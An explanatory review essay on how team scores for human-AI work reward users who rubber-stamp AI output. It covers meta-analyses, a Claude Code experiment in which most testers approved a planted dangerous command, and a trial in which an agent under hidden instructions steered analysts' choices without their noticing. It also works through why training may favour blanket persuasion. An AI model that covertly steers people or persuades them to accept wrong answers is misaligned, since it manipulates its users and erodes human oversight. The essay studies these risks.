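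Collins is right about the arithmetic, which matters more than the famous comparison for a developer optimizing the team score. On a yes-or-no decision, rejecting a correct recommendation always produces a mistake, and these recruiters rejected many. A developer who persuaded them to stop would have gained 10 points or more, far more than was possible by swapping in a weaker AI to keep them alert. The experiment didn't involve training on the score, but it shows how strong a developer's incentive to encourage rubber-stamping could be.

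### When people overestimate the AI

In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) ask when making an AI larger and more capable fails to help the people who work with it. Their worker has a fixed number of hours. Each project takes a setup time t₀, then the AI attempts it and fails with probability f, and then the worker reviews the output for a time t. Longer review leaves fewer failures uncorrected, a share e^(−t) of them. The worker picks t to get the most successes per hour, that is, to maximize

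(1 − f·e^(−t)) / (t₀ + t).

Qi and Wang prove that if the worker knows how good the AI is, a more capable AI never lowers total output. Reviews get shorter, and the worker uses the time saved for more projects. The figures below are for 100 hours with a setup time of one hour.

| AI's success rate | Review per project | Projects attempted | Share that succeed | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.15 hours | 47 | 68% | 32 |
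| 39% | 0.36 hours | 74 | 58% | 42 |
| 50% | None | 100 | 50% | 50 |

As the AI improves, output rises but the share of projects that succeed falls from 68 to 50 percent, so a team score that counts finished work would go up while one that counts accuracy per task would go down. Likewise, in the checking example, when the AI improves from 84 to 86 percent, the reviewer's own payoff, after a deduction for checking, rises from 84.2 to 86 even though the team's accuracy falls. If people judge the AI correctly, its improvement never lowers the payoff they are maximizing, but it can lower their score on the leaderboard.

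The paradox in the title requires a mistaken belief about the AI. If the worker overestimates the AI by enough, total output can fall as the AI gets larger. Suppose the AI succeeds 21 percent of the time and the worker thinks it succeeds 50 percent of the time. The worker then reviews nothing and gets 21 successes in 100 hours. The worker would get 36 with an accurate belief and 32 with no AI. Underestimating the AI is less harmful. Output still grows with the AI's abilities, but more slowly, because the worker spends too long on each project.

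Experience could correct such mistakes, but Qi and Wang give reasons to expect them to last. An AI's accuracy varies a lot between tasks, new versions arrive every few months, and people who override the AI often never learn whether it was right. All of this is theory, with no data on how far workers actually overestimate AI. But it shows that rational approval and mistaken approval are separate problems. Better information about the AI's accuracy would correct mistaken approval, but it would not change what the reviewer in the checking example does, because her approval is already rational.

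### Training the AI to fit the person

People who favor training on team performance can reply that in these models the AI is fixed and only the human adapts. A developer who optimizes the team score can also change the AI.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, published in its final form in 2021, did this for a user who either accepts the AI's answer or solves the case alone. The AI chooses between two answers and reports its confidence. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one costs k, and solving costs an extra λ in effort. If the user is right with probability a when solving, accepting is the better choice whenever the AI's confidence is at least

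a − λ / (1 + k).

For a perfectly accurate user with λ = 0.5 and k = 1, the threshold is 75 percent. Below it, the user ignores the AI's answer, so the answer makes no difference. An AI trained in the usual way still uses part of its capacity to get those cases right. Training for the team's expected payoff instead lets the AI trade accuracy on cases the user will take over for accuracy on cases where the user will accept its answer.

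Bansal and colleagues compared the two methods on two artificial datasets and four real ones, covering credit, reoffending and hospital deaths. Expected payoff usually rose, and the AI's solo accuracy usually fell. On one of the credit datasets, the team-trained AI had low confidence in all its predictions, so the user solved every case. Its solo accuracy dropped from 73 to 48 percent, but the team did slightly better because, with those payoffs, the user was better off without the AI. This is the opposite of rubber-stamping, so optimizing for the team does not always reduce people's role.

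Expected payoff is calculated from the AI's stated confidence. When Bansal and colleagues counted what the team would actually have earned from right and wrong decisions, the team-trained AI did worse than the ordinary one on all four real datasets, a small-scale Goodhart failure. In predicting hospital deaths, team training raised a simple model's expected payoff from 0.69 to 0.76 but lowered its actual payoff from 0.80 to 0.77.

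The other complication is that the user in this setup approves confident recommendations without checking them, and training tended to produce more confident recommendations. Bansal and colleagues warn that in real settings "the policy that we studied can be dangerous." Their study also had no human participants, and it assumed a rational user who trusts the AI's confidence figures completely and is equally accurate on every case.

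In *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) model users who follow their own judgment when they feel sure. When unsure, these users follow the AI with a probability that depends on how often it agreed with them on the cases they felt sure about. Training a single AI for such a team requires a compromise, because the AI helps people by correcting them but needs to agree with them to win their trust. Amin and colleagues therefore also trained two AIs, one to agree and one to correct, and switched between them case by case. Their tests used photographs of dogs and everyday objects.

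| AI | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for its own accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Trained for team accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two AIs with switching | 82.6% | 75.1% |

People alone scored 65.1 percent. The AI trained for team accuracy was worse alone but better in the team, with a synergy of nearly 6 points, which supports Bansal and colleagues' argument. Amin and colleagues recommend the switching system, which has the highest team score. But it would have scored 82.6 percent by itself, so its synergy is about −7.5 points. It would still rank first on a leaderboard of team scores, and its developer could then gain another 7 points by getting users to accept everything.

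The users in this study were also simulated, but Amin and colleagues based them on 4,644 human judgments of 500 images. They also stopped training each AI when it reached human accuracy, about 65 percent, to leave room for a human contribution. A company competing on team scores would have no reason to stop training at that point.

### Handing over the hard cases

*Learning to defer* is a related family of methods in which the system decides, case by case, whether to answer or to pass the case to a person. If it keeps a share k of the cases and gets a fraction q of them right, and the person gets a fraction h of the others right, the team score is

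T = k·q + (1 − k)·h.

Training or tuning looks for the division of cases between the AI and the person that maximizes the team score T, sometimes with a penalty for the person's time. On cases assigned to the person, there may be no AI answer to approve, so the person has to do the work.

A study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), *Human-AI Complementarity*, suggests that handing some decisions to people can improve accuracy even when the AI is better overall. Crowd workers and an AI checked 1,918 AI-written sentences for factual errors. The AI was right on 87.7 percent of them, and the majority vote of the workers on 80.6 percent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right on only 60.5 percent and the workers on 71.3 percent. Giving those sentences to the workers raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent. When the workers could also see evidence the AI had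 found, without its verdict, overall accuracy reached 91.3 percent. Showing them the AI's verdict and confidence made them rely on the AI too much.

The acceptance model explains why sorting helps. With the figures from the earlier example, a check is worth about 8 to the reviewer on the hard sentences, where the AI is wrong 40 percent of the time, and only 1.5 on the rest. Sorting directs her effort to the hard sentences, so no person looks at the other 85 percent. This is more honest than having someone approve each of those sentences without checking it, but people then contribute only on the sentences sent to them, and that share shrinks as the AI improves. If the AI became better than people on every group of cases it could pick out, the best division of work would give people no cases, and T would again equal p.

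These methods usually take the person's accuracy as fixed, as both Huang and colleagues and Jain and colleagues point out, but it changed in the fact-checking experiments. As the workers gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and help that steered them toward an answer became harmful. A division of labor tuned to workers' accuracy one month may therefore be wrong the next. Because h also depends on effort, a person who receives only hard cases all day might not stay as accurate as they were when the system was tuned.

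### Efficient for whom?

If the AI is right 95 percent of the time and checking takes more effort than it is worth, the doctor who signs without reading is arguably using her time sensibly, and calling this a failure seems unfair to her.

Interviews with users of AI agents partly support this. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants said they adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Several said they deliberately chose to do less, but some noticed a lapse only afterwards. One had relaxed until the AI cited an article that did not exist, which "snapped me out of it". A reviewer who has stopped reading will have difficulty noticing a change in the AI's accuracy. If a hospital bought a new scanner and the AI's accuracy fell from 90 to 80 percent, checking would become worthwhile again in the example, but she might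 not find out for months.

Her calculation may also leave out other people, because V is only what a correct diagnosis is worth to *her*. If it is worth ten times as much once the patient's interests count, checking is worthwhile until the AI reaches 98.5 percent accuracy. Between 85 and 98.5 percent, it makes sense for her to skip checks that ought to happen. Huang and colleagues build this gap into their model by assuming that the institution has more to lose from a mistake than the worker does. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the gap will widen across the economy, because AI cuts the cost of producing work much faster than people can cut the cost of verifying it. Firms then profit from releasing unchecked work, while much of the risk falls on others.

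Above 98.5 percent, the doctor is right to approve everything, at least within the model, because checking wastes her time even when the patient's interests count in full. But when she approves everything, T equals p, so the team score gives developers the same incentive as the AI-only benchmarks it was meant to improve on. She may still have something to offer besides catching errors, such as information from the patient that isn't in the file, but the developer has little reason to ask her for it if raising p is easier.

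## How often human review adds to or subtracts from what the AI does alone

In most experiments, people do better with AI than without it, but the pair does worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The largest body of evidence for this comes from a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find the papers, extract the numbers and repeat the analysis as new work appears. Its October 2026 run covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, all on people working with generative AI.

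### What the averages can and can't reveal

An effect size expresses a difference between two groups on a scale that doesn't depend on the task. Vaccaro and colleagues use Hedges' g:

g = J·(M₁ − M₂) / s,

where M₁ is the team's average score, M₂ is the average it is compared with, and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for a tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. If unaided doctors averaged 70 points with a standard deviation of 10, a g of 0.5 would mean that doctors with AI averaged about 75.

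Average augmentation, the team's gain over the unaided human, was g = 0.53 (95 percent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61), which would be about 5 points on the doctors' scale. Average synergy, the team's score relative to the better solo performer, was g = −0.35 (95 percent confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18), which would put the team about 3.5 points below that performer.

The second comparison rests on far less evidence. Only 171 of the effect sizes (fewer than a tenth), from 54 of the 451 experiments, came with an AI-alone score. The other experiments could not have revealed rubber-stamping. Suppose unaided people get 70 percent of cases right, the AI gets 90 percent, and people with the AI approve all its answers. The team then scores 90 percent, and experimenters who never measured the AI alone report a gain of 20 points from working with it.

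In the experiments that measured the AI alone, teams beat unaided people by a wide margin when the AI was the stronger partner, but not when the human was. This suggests that much of the gain comes from people adopting AI answers that are better than their own, but it doesn't prove it, since a strong AI might also help people think.

Vaccaro and colleagues also found that synergy and augmentation were higher when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task, and that augmentation was higher when the AI gave explanations. They treat these results as descriptive because they tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and because the factors overlap between experiments.

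Several other limits apply to the averages:

- The experiments differ enormously. About 93 percent of the variation in results reflects real differences between them and not sampling error, so the average says little about any particular hospital or office.
- Small experiments reported larger augmentation than big ones, which can happen when disappointing small studies stay unpublished.
- Removing 8 outlying experiments shrinks the synergy estimate from −0.35 to −0.20, although it remains clearly negative.
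- The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers. Because peer review is slow, many of the AI systems in them were probably weaker than those people use now.

The AI agents may also have made mistakes. A second AI model rechecked 30 papers at each stage and found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes, but the audit was small, and different models can make the same mistakes.

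The result matches earlier work. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. They found augmentation of 0.64 and synergy of −0.23. They included only experiments that scored humans alone, AI alone and the team, so they had broader evidence on synergy than the newer analysis. The two sets of studies hardly overlap, so the pattern is unlikely to be specific to one generation of technology.

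### Matching the AI and falling below it

When the AI is the stronger partner, negative synergy suggests that people override the AI too often, though it is sometimes taken as evidence that they approve whatever it produces. A person who accepted every answer would score exactly what the AI scores, and synergy would be zero. In the 2024 data, synergy in these cases averaged −0.54. People made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems studied, so on average they must have replaced more correct answers than they fixed wrong ones. When the human was the stronger partner, synergy averaged +0.46.

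The average can include some reviewers who accept whatever the AI says and others who overrule it far too often. A team that scores exactly the same as the AI may not have accepted all its answers, because reviewers may have corrected as many as they ruined. Telling these cases apart requires a case-by-case record of what people accepted and rejected.

When a team scores lower than the AI alone, as with Dell'Acqua's recruiters, a developer can easily raise the team's score by persuading people to stop overruling the AI. This doesn't help if the team already approves everything.

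The table gives three examples. The first two come from experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, which Vaccaro and colleagues discuss in their 2024 paper. The third comes from a study of physicians by Goh and colleagues, as summarized in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a 2026 review by Margondai, Rader and colleagues.

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Team | Team minus AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | −4 |
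| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | +17 |
| Diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4 | 74% | 92% | 76% | −16 |

The hotel and bird experiments used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI of the same accuracy. Under the acceptance model, people improve on an AI that is right 73 percent of the time only if they are at least 2.7 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one (0.73/0.27). They did so with birds but not with hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI on it. If so, human review adds least on tasks that people do poorly, where they most need help.

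The physicians are the clearest case. Access to GPT-4 raised their score by only 2 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than they did. A hospital that measured only the improvement in physicians' scores would conclude that the model was nearly useless.

People can also trust an AI both too little and too much. Margondai and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists gave too little weight to AI predictions, and another in which radiologists' accuracy in reading mammograms fell from about 80 percent to between 20 and 45 percent when a supposed AI gave them wrong suggestions. A team score combines both kinds of mistake, so an AI that made people more trusting could raise the score by reducing the first kind while making the second worse.

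These experiments may underrate people, because most gave them little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers of the 2024 meta-analysis in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. The typical study had one session, a median of 30 trials, no practice and no feedback on whether a decision had been right. Only 10 papers had conditions with such feedback. Synergy averaged 0.12 in those conditions and −0.17 in conditions without feedback. The difference was larger where the AI also explained its answers (0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without).

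That is encouraging but weak evidence, since no study in the set directly compared people with and without feedback. In the three studies with usable trial-by-trial data, Berger and colleagues found that participants came to align with the better-performing AI when the task gave them informative signals. That moves a team's score up toward the AI's own, but to exceed it, people would have to learn where the AI is wrong.

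### Approving commands from a coding agent

The largest published figures on approval outside the laboratory concern Claude Code, a program in which Anthropic's AI model writes and runs software on a user's computer. In its standard setting at the time, the program asked permission before running many commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of these requests but rejected 39 percent of the plans the program presented for the work.

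Most of the commands were probably safe, and a careful reviewer would have approved those too, so the 97 percent approval rate does not by itself show that people weren't reading. The contrast with plans is more informative, although it also has an innocent explanation. Users may reject a sound plan because they want something else, but they are less likely to have preferences about a single command. People seem to engage much more with questions about their aims than with technical checks that come up dozens of times a day and rarely find a problem.

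Anthropic had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers to find out whether people were reading permission requests. During each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, blocked it. The rate was about 17 percent among testers who saw the command early in a session and about 5 percent among those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

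The testers accepted 86 percent of wrong outputs, so β in the acceptance model is 0.864. If they rejected ordinary commands about as rarely as Claude Code's users do, they would have blocked dangerous commands around four times as often as ordinary ones, which suggests a little discernment. This comparison is rough because the experiment has no direct figure for safe commands, so the two rates come from different groups.

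Anthropic also ran the same commands through a separate AI classifier that automatically approves or blocks each action. It blocked 937 of the 1,053, and the testers caught only 6 of those it let through. Requiring human approval as well would have raised the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 percent, but it would have interrupted people throughout their work.

Readers have good reason to discount these numbers somewhat. Anthropic published them to justify replacing human approval with the classifier as the default, so it had an interest in people doing badly. The testers were working on a project that wasn't theirs, in an environment built for the study, and had no files to lose. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. A programmer working on her own company's database would presumably read more carefully. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous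 command appeared, so the testers who saw it late may have differed from the others in more than fatigue.

Real sessions showed a smaller difference in the same direction. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those using the classifier. An AI model graded the sessions, and users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

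Many users had in effect already stopped reviewing. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. An experiment that requires people to review the AI's work may therefore overstate how much checking happens when they can opt out.

### Physicians with an AI that gets worse

A reviewer who approves nearly everything from a reliable AI might still become more careful if the AI began to fail. A randomized trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026 tested this with 48 physicians who classified heart sounds with the help of an AI. The experimenters lowered the AI's reliability from 90 percent to 60, 50, and finally zero. In a short commentary on the trial, *A human in the loop is not a control*, Neely (2026) reports that the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 to about 58 percent.

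Neely takes this as a warning that human oversight doesn't work unless someone has tested it. If "reliability" means the share of correct answers, the physicians started about 9 points below the AI they were supervising, so they must have rejected a fair number of its correct answers. At the end, a person who accepted every answer from the AI would have scored zero, so the same physicians' judgment added all 58 points.

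This suggests that a team score measured only while the AI works well will undervalue the reviewers. A hospital that trained its physicians, or its AI, to close the 9-point gap would see its score rise, but might lose some of the independence that produced the 58 percent score. The trial didn't involve such training, so it doesn't show whether that loss would occur. Neely's summary also gives no score for physicians without an AI, so it is unclear how far below their normal level 58 percent is.

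Only 12.5 percent of the physicians volunteered that the system had become less reliable, and 37.5 percent said so when the experimenters asked directly. Most seem to have rejected individual answers without concluding that the AI had failed. In practice, someone has to reach that conclusion before the system is switched off.

Requiring one group of physicians to form their own judgment before seeing the AI's didn't improve their performance. In the final block, this group got 52 percent right, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first. Designers often recommend judging first as a safeguard because they expect people who have already committed to an answer to be harder to sway.

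That result is surprising and may partly be due to chance because each group had so few physicians. Neely gives no margin of error but lists other limits: the trial covered one diagnostic skill in a laboratory, 38 percent of the physicians were still in training, and real systems seldom fail so abruptly. In the last block, what the physicians heard also deliberately didn't match what they saw, which may have confused them independently of the AI. The trial gives reason to doubt that judging first is a reliable remedy, but it is hardly enough to show that judging first does harm.

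### When good advice doesn't get through

In some settings people use very little of what an AI offers, so approving too readily cannot be the whole problem. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain written descriptions of a medical problem, such as a sudden severe headache. The participants had to decide what kind of care they needed, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they thought relevant. Some used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly web searches.

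Given the full descriptions, the chatbots alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 34.5 percent. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The chatbots alone chose the right care 56.3 percent of the time, and their users did so less than 44.2 percent of the time, about the same as the control group. In naming conditions, these teams did worse than both the AI alone and people without it, so even augmentation was negative.

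In the transcripts, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 percent of conversations, down from 95 percent when working alone. One reason was that people left out necessary information, as they did in the opening messages of 16 of the 30 conversations Bean and colleagues read closely. The chatbots also made mistakes. Two users described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was told to go to hospital and the other to lie down in a dark room.

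About half of the relevant conditions that came up were missing from the final answer. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were correct. The participants' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 percent were correct. So participants discarded many of the suggestions, and they chose which to keep only slightly better than if they had picked at random.

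Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because a single match counted as correct and a longer list has more chances of a match. The AI models also date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at drawing information out of people. But the study identifies a problem that the acceptance model leaves out, because that model starts after the AI has produced an answer. In the study, the quality of the answer depended on what the person said first.

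It also shows that the AI-alone score can be a misleading baseline. The chatbots reached 94.9 percent because a group of doctors had already turned each case into a clear written description. A real patient with a headache has no such description, and without the patient the AI has nothing to work on. Most of the 60-point shortfall therefore reflects how badly people and chatbots exchanged information, and is a poor measure of how much people interfere. A developer could close much of it by having the chatbot ask better questions, which would raise the team score by using more of what the person knows.

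A developer who tested with simulated patients could easily miss this. When Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patients, the simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of cases, far more often than real people did. The simulations also didn't predict which cases real people would find hard. Optimizing a team score against simulated people is much cheaper than using real ones, but it might fix problems that real users don't have.

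### Chess players and their engines

Chess has the longest record of human-AI teams, and it spans the period when chess programs went from useful aids to much stronger players than their human partners. Garry Kasparov introduced the format in 1998 in a match in León, Spain, where he and Veselin Topalov could each consult a computer. Between 2005 and 2008, eight "freestyle" tournaments were open to any combination of people and machines. Two amateurs who were expert with chess software won the first, ahead of grandmasters.

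Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, write that human-machine teams consistently took first place in freestyle chess events, although the programs were by then stronger than any person. However, lists of winners credit one of the eight titles to the chess computer Hydra. The teams' advantage also looks smaller when their moves are analyzed. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a stronger engine from 2013 to grade 850 freestyle performances and about as many by computers from the same years. The teams accounted for 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the engine's top-ranked move, but their errors were slightly larger on average than the computers'.

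The humans often contributed skills other than chess. *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared the same players in ordinary tournaments, in centaur tournaments, and in tournaments where engines played by themselves after people had selected and tuned them. Strength at ordinary chess was unrelated, or even negatively related, to success with an engine, which depended on skill at choosing, adjusting and working with the machine. These players still made a difference by the swap test, but measuring the quality of their own moves would not have revealed it.

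The advantage didn't last. In a large freestyle event in 2017, a computer engine came first and the best human-machine team third. Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use engines, changed in the same way. Edwards (2023), who had just won the world championship, describes this change in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. In one earlier game, the engines of the time favored castling, which led to a drawn endgame. Edwards found a rook move that led to a won endgame, because he could see further ahead in that kind of position than the engines could.

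Such chances have become rare since engines began to use neural networks. An early world champion finished with 12 more wins than losses. Edwards won his title with only 2 more wins than losses, and he owed one of those wins to a clerical error. He reports that strong tournaments now regularly end without a single win. These draws show that it hardly matters any more which human is on the team. They don't prove that the humans add nothing, because every player has an engine and none of the games pits a team against an engine alone.

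In a chess simulation, Shoresh and Loewenstein paired a program trained to imitate human play with an engine that had learned only by playing itself. A third program, the manager, chose between their moves when they disagreed. When the partners were of similar strength, the better one alone scored 0.40 per game against a fixed opponent, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. The team scored up to 0.50 with a manager that had expert knowledge of chess, and reached 0.54 with one trained only to recognize which partner to trust.

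As the engine got stronger, both managers' advantage shrank, and at the larger gaps in strength neither of them beat the engine playing alone. A manager that could look ahead at how each choice would turn out still beat it, even with very unequal partners. It let the weaker player decide only in a few positions where the choice mattered a great deal. The humanlike player could still improve the team's play, but neither realistic manager could tell when.

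## Systems that raise the score by persuading the user to accept

A developer who wants people to overrule an accurate AI less often can either help them recognize which answers are right or use *blanket persuasion*. Blanket persuasion here means anything that makes people more willing to accept every answer, right or wrong, such as a confident tone or a one-sided argument. Under some conditions, it raises the team's score even when that score is based on an answer key.

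### When blanket persuasion pays

In the acceptance model, suppose persuasion raises α and β, the chances that a person accepts a correct answer and a wrong one, by the same amount. Accepting one more correct answer helps only if the person would otherwise have got the case wrong, so the gain is proportional to p(1 − h_c). Accepting one more wrong answer hurts only if the person would have found the right one, so the loss is proportional to (1 − p)h_w. Persuasion therefore raises the team score whenever

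p / (1 − p) > h_w / (1 − h_c).

A person might still get 80 percent of cases right after rejecting a correct answer from the AI (h_c = 0.8) and 40 percent right after rejecting a wrong one (h_w = 0.4). Persuading that person to accept then raises the team score if the AI's odds of being correct exceed h_w / (1 − h_c) = 2, which means the AI is more than two-thirds accurate.

| What the person accepts | Team score, AI 90% accurate | Team score, AI 60% accurate |
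|---|---|---|
| 70% of all answers | 0.858 | 0.612 |
| 80% of correct answers, 40% of wrong ones | 0.888 | 0.672 |
| Everything | 0.900 | 0.600 |
| All correct answers, no wrong ones | 0.940 | 0.760 |

With the better AI, persuading the person in the first row to accept every answer raises the team's score by 4.2 points. The person in the second row accepts correct answers twice as often as wrong ones, but the team still gains 1.2 points if she accepts everything. With the weaker AI, the same persuasion lowers the team's score by 1.2 points for the first person and 7.2 for the second.

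Scoring against an answer key therefore discourages persuasion only where the AI is weak. Suppose a developer trains an assistant on cases where it is right 90 percent of the time, and a hospital uses it on harder cases where it is right 60 percent of the time. A persuasive style that raised the score in training would now lead to fewer correct diagnoses. If the score counts the user's approval as success, persuasion raises it no matter how accurate the AI is, because every acceptance adds a point.

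Some persuasion would be good for patients. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which an AI outperformed two-thirds of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions didn't improve the radiologists' average performance, and they frequently overrode it even when it was confident. A more persuasive AI might have helped them. But in the example above, if the AI persuades people to accept everything, the team still scores 4 points lower than it would with perfect discernment, and their judgment no longer affects the result.

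### Why training may find persuasion first

Suppose the 90 percent accurate AI is trained on 1,000 cases with the person who accepts 70 percent of all answers. She rejects 270 correct answers and gets 54 of those cases wrong. She also rejects 30 wrong answers and gets 12 of those cases right. If the AI persuades her to accept everything, the team gains the 54 and loses the 12, a net gain of 42. If she instead accepted every correct answer and rejected every wrong one, the team would gain 82 cases, the same 54 plus 28 in which she now accepts a wrong answer but would be right on her own. Blanket persuasion therefore achieves about half the possible improvement, and the AI can do it by writing every answer in the same way.

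Discernment is harder to produce because the AI would have to write differently when it is wrong. If it could detect that an answer was wrong, it could usually give a different one, so the remaining mistakes are mostly ones it can't identify individually. It may still be able to identify kinds of cases on which it is less reliable. The same threshold applies within each kind, so in this example a warning that makes the person reject an answer raises the score only on kinds of cases where the AI is right less than two-thirds of the time.

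In principle, training against an answer key would teach a well-calibrated AI to warn people about those cases and persuade them on the rest. But an AI that is right 90 percent of the time has few such cases to learn from. In the example, a well-placed warning can add a point in only 28 of 1,000 cases, compared with 54 for a more persuasive tone.

This arithmetic argument assumes that an AI can get people to accept more of its output without giving them better reasons to. Two experiments are relevant to that assumption. The first looks at how far an AI can steer skilled people, and the second at what a language model learns when it is rewarded for approval.

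### Analysts who followed a coin flip

*Who's Aligned to Whom* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomized trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of policies and programs. All three researchers are affiliated with Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, the agent used in the trial. The practitioners spent about an hour analyzing data from a fictional farming cooperative. About 40 percent of its members had signed up for an advisory service, and the board wanted to know whether to extend the service to everyone or end it. The board would extend it if farms' productivity rose by about 3 to 4 percent.

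The board hadn't said how to measure productivity. The analysts had to make that choice and three others, each with two defensible options. A virtual coin flip secretly determined which option the agent would favor for each decision and which final recommendation it would support. Hidden instructions told the agent to argue for its assigned option as well as the data allowed, without lying or falsifying anything, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The rates for each decision come from 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial.

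| Decision | Options | Analysts who followed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weight of each farm | All farms equal, or bigger producers count more | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Compare changes over time, or compare levels and adjust for other differences | 82% |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms only, or all members | 81% |

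Across all four decisions, the analysts chose the agent's side 86 percent of the time, compared with about half the time expected if the agent had no influence. That is, switching the agent's side from the first option to the second raised the chance that an analyst chose the second by 72 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 60 to 83).

According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent stated its side before the analyst had taken a position in 77 percent of the decisions. In 39 percent, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely explained why a competent colleague might choose the other option, and Herdagdelen and colleagues attribute its influence to "making the case for only one option."

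Analysts who already had a view also often changed their minds. In the 38 cases where they stated a preference before the agent did, they switched 60 percent of the time when the agent disagreed and 6 percent when it agreed. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan. When the agent argued against two of the plan's choices, the analyst accepted its recommendation in a one-line reply.

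The effect on the final recommendation was weaker. When the agent favored extending the service, 54 percent of the analysts recommended extending it, compared with 36 percent when the agent favored ending it. In the planned analysis, the effect was 17 percentage points, a difference that chance could plausibly explain (p-value = 0.069). A related planned test of whether the agent could get analysts to recommend a policy that didn't fit their own estimate was also inconclusive.

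But by then the four earlier choices had left little to decide. Each could move the estimate by several percentage points, easily enough to cross the board's threshold. The coin flips for those four choices alone predicted 82 percent of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one. This analysis was exploratory and deserves less weight than the planned ones, but it suggests that the agent influenced the recommendation mainly through the earlier steps.

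The researchers publicly registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registration normally prevents people from choosing the most flattering analysis after they see the data, so the delay would matter for a borderline result, but it is unlikely to have produced a 72-point effect.

Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open a more serious question, which is whether the agent persuaded the analysts or they simply went along with it. Both options were defensible, the cooperative didn't exist, and the analysts knew little about farming, so they had little reason to argue. An analyst who thinks a choice is close to a toss-up may reasonably let someone else make it. The difference hardly matters to a developer whose score rises with acceptance, because the score rises either way.

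### What the analysts said afterwards

When the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, some nearly word for word. Only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer, and 52 percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Analysts who had followed the agent on all four decisions were about as confident as the rest (71 versus 73 on a 100-point scale).

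An evaluator who asked the analysts whether the result was theirs, or read their justifications, would have missed most of the agent's influence. But these results don't prove that the agent planted ideas in people's minds, although 新智元 treats them as proof. The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and people who are asked why they chose a method normally give the reason, not where they heard it. People also repeat a colleague's good argument without credit.

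People can also be influenced by things other than AI without acknowledging it. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave people property listings with manipulated asking prices. The prices influenced estate agents with an average of seven to nine years' experience as strongly as they influenced students, but the students admitted it and the agents mostly denied it. In the analyst trial, experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI also made no reliable difference, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). But with a sample of 50, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference, and nearly a third of the analysts had worked in the field for two years or less.

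### Why a quality score would call this team a success

Eleven more analysts did the task without AI. Reviewers found serious errors in method or code in the work of 6 of them (55 percent), compared with 3 of the 50 who used the agent (6 percent). The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it.

These eleven people had chosen to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others in skill or motivation, and with so few of them the true error rate could be anywhere from about a quarter to four-fifths. If the comparison is fair, the agent raised the share of reports free of serious errors from 45 to 94 percent, an augmentation of 49 points, and the work took less time. The team with the agent is a success on almost any measure of quality, and the cooperative would probably be right to prefer its reports.

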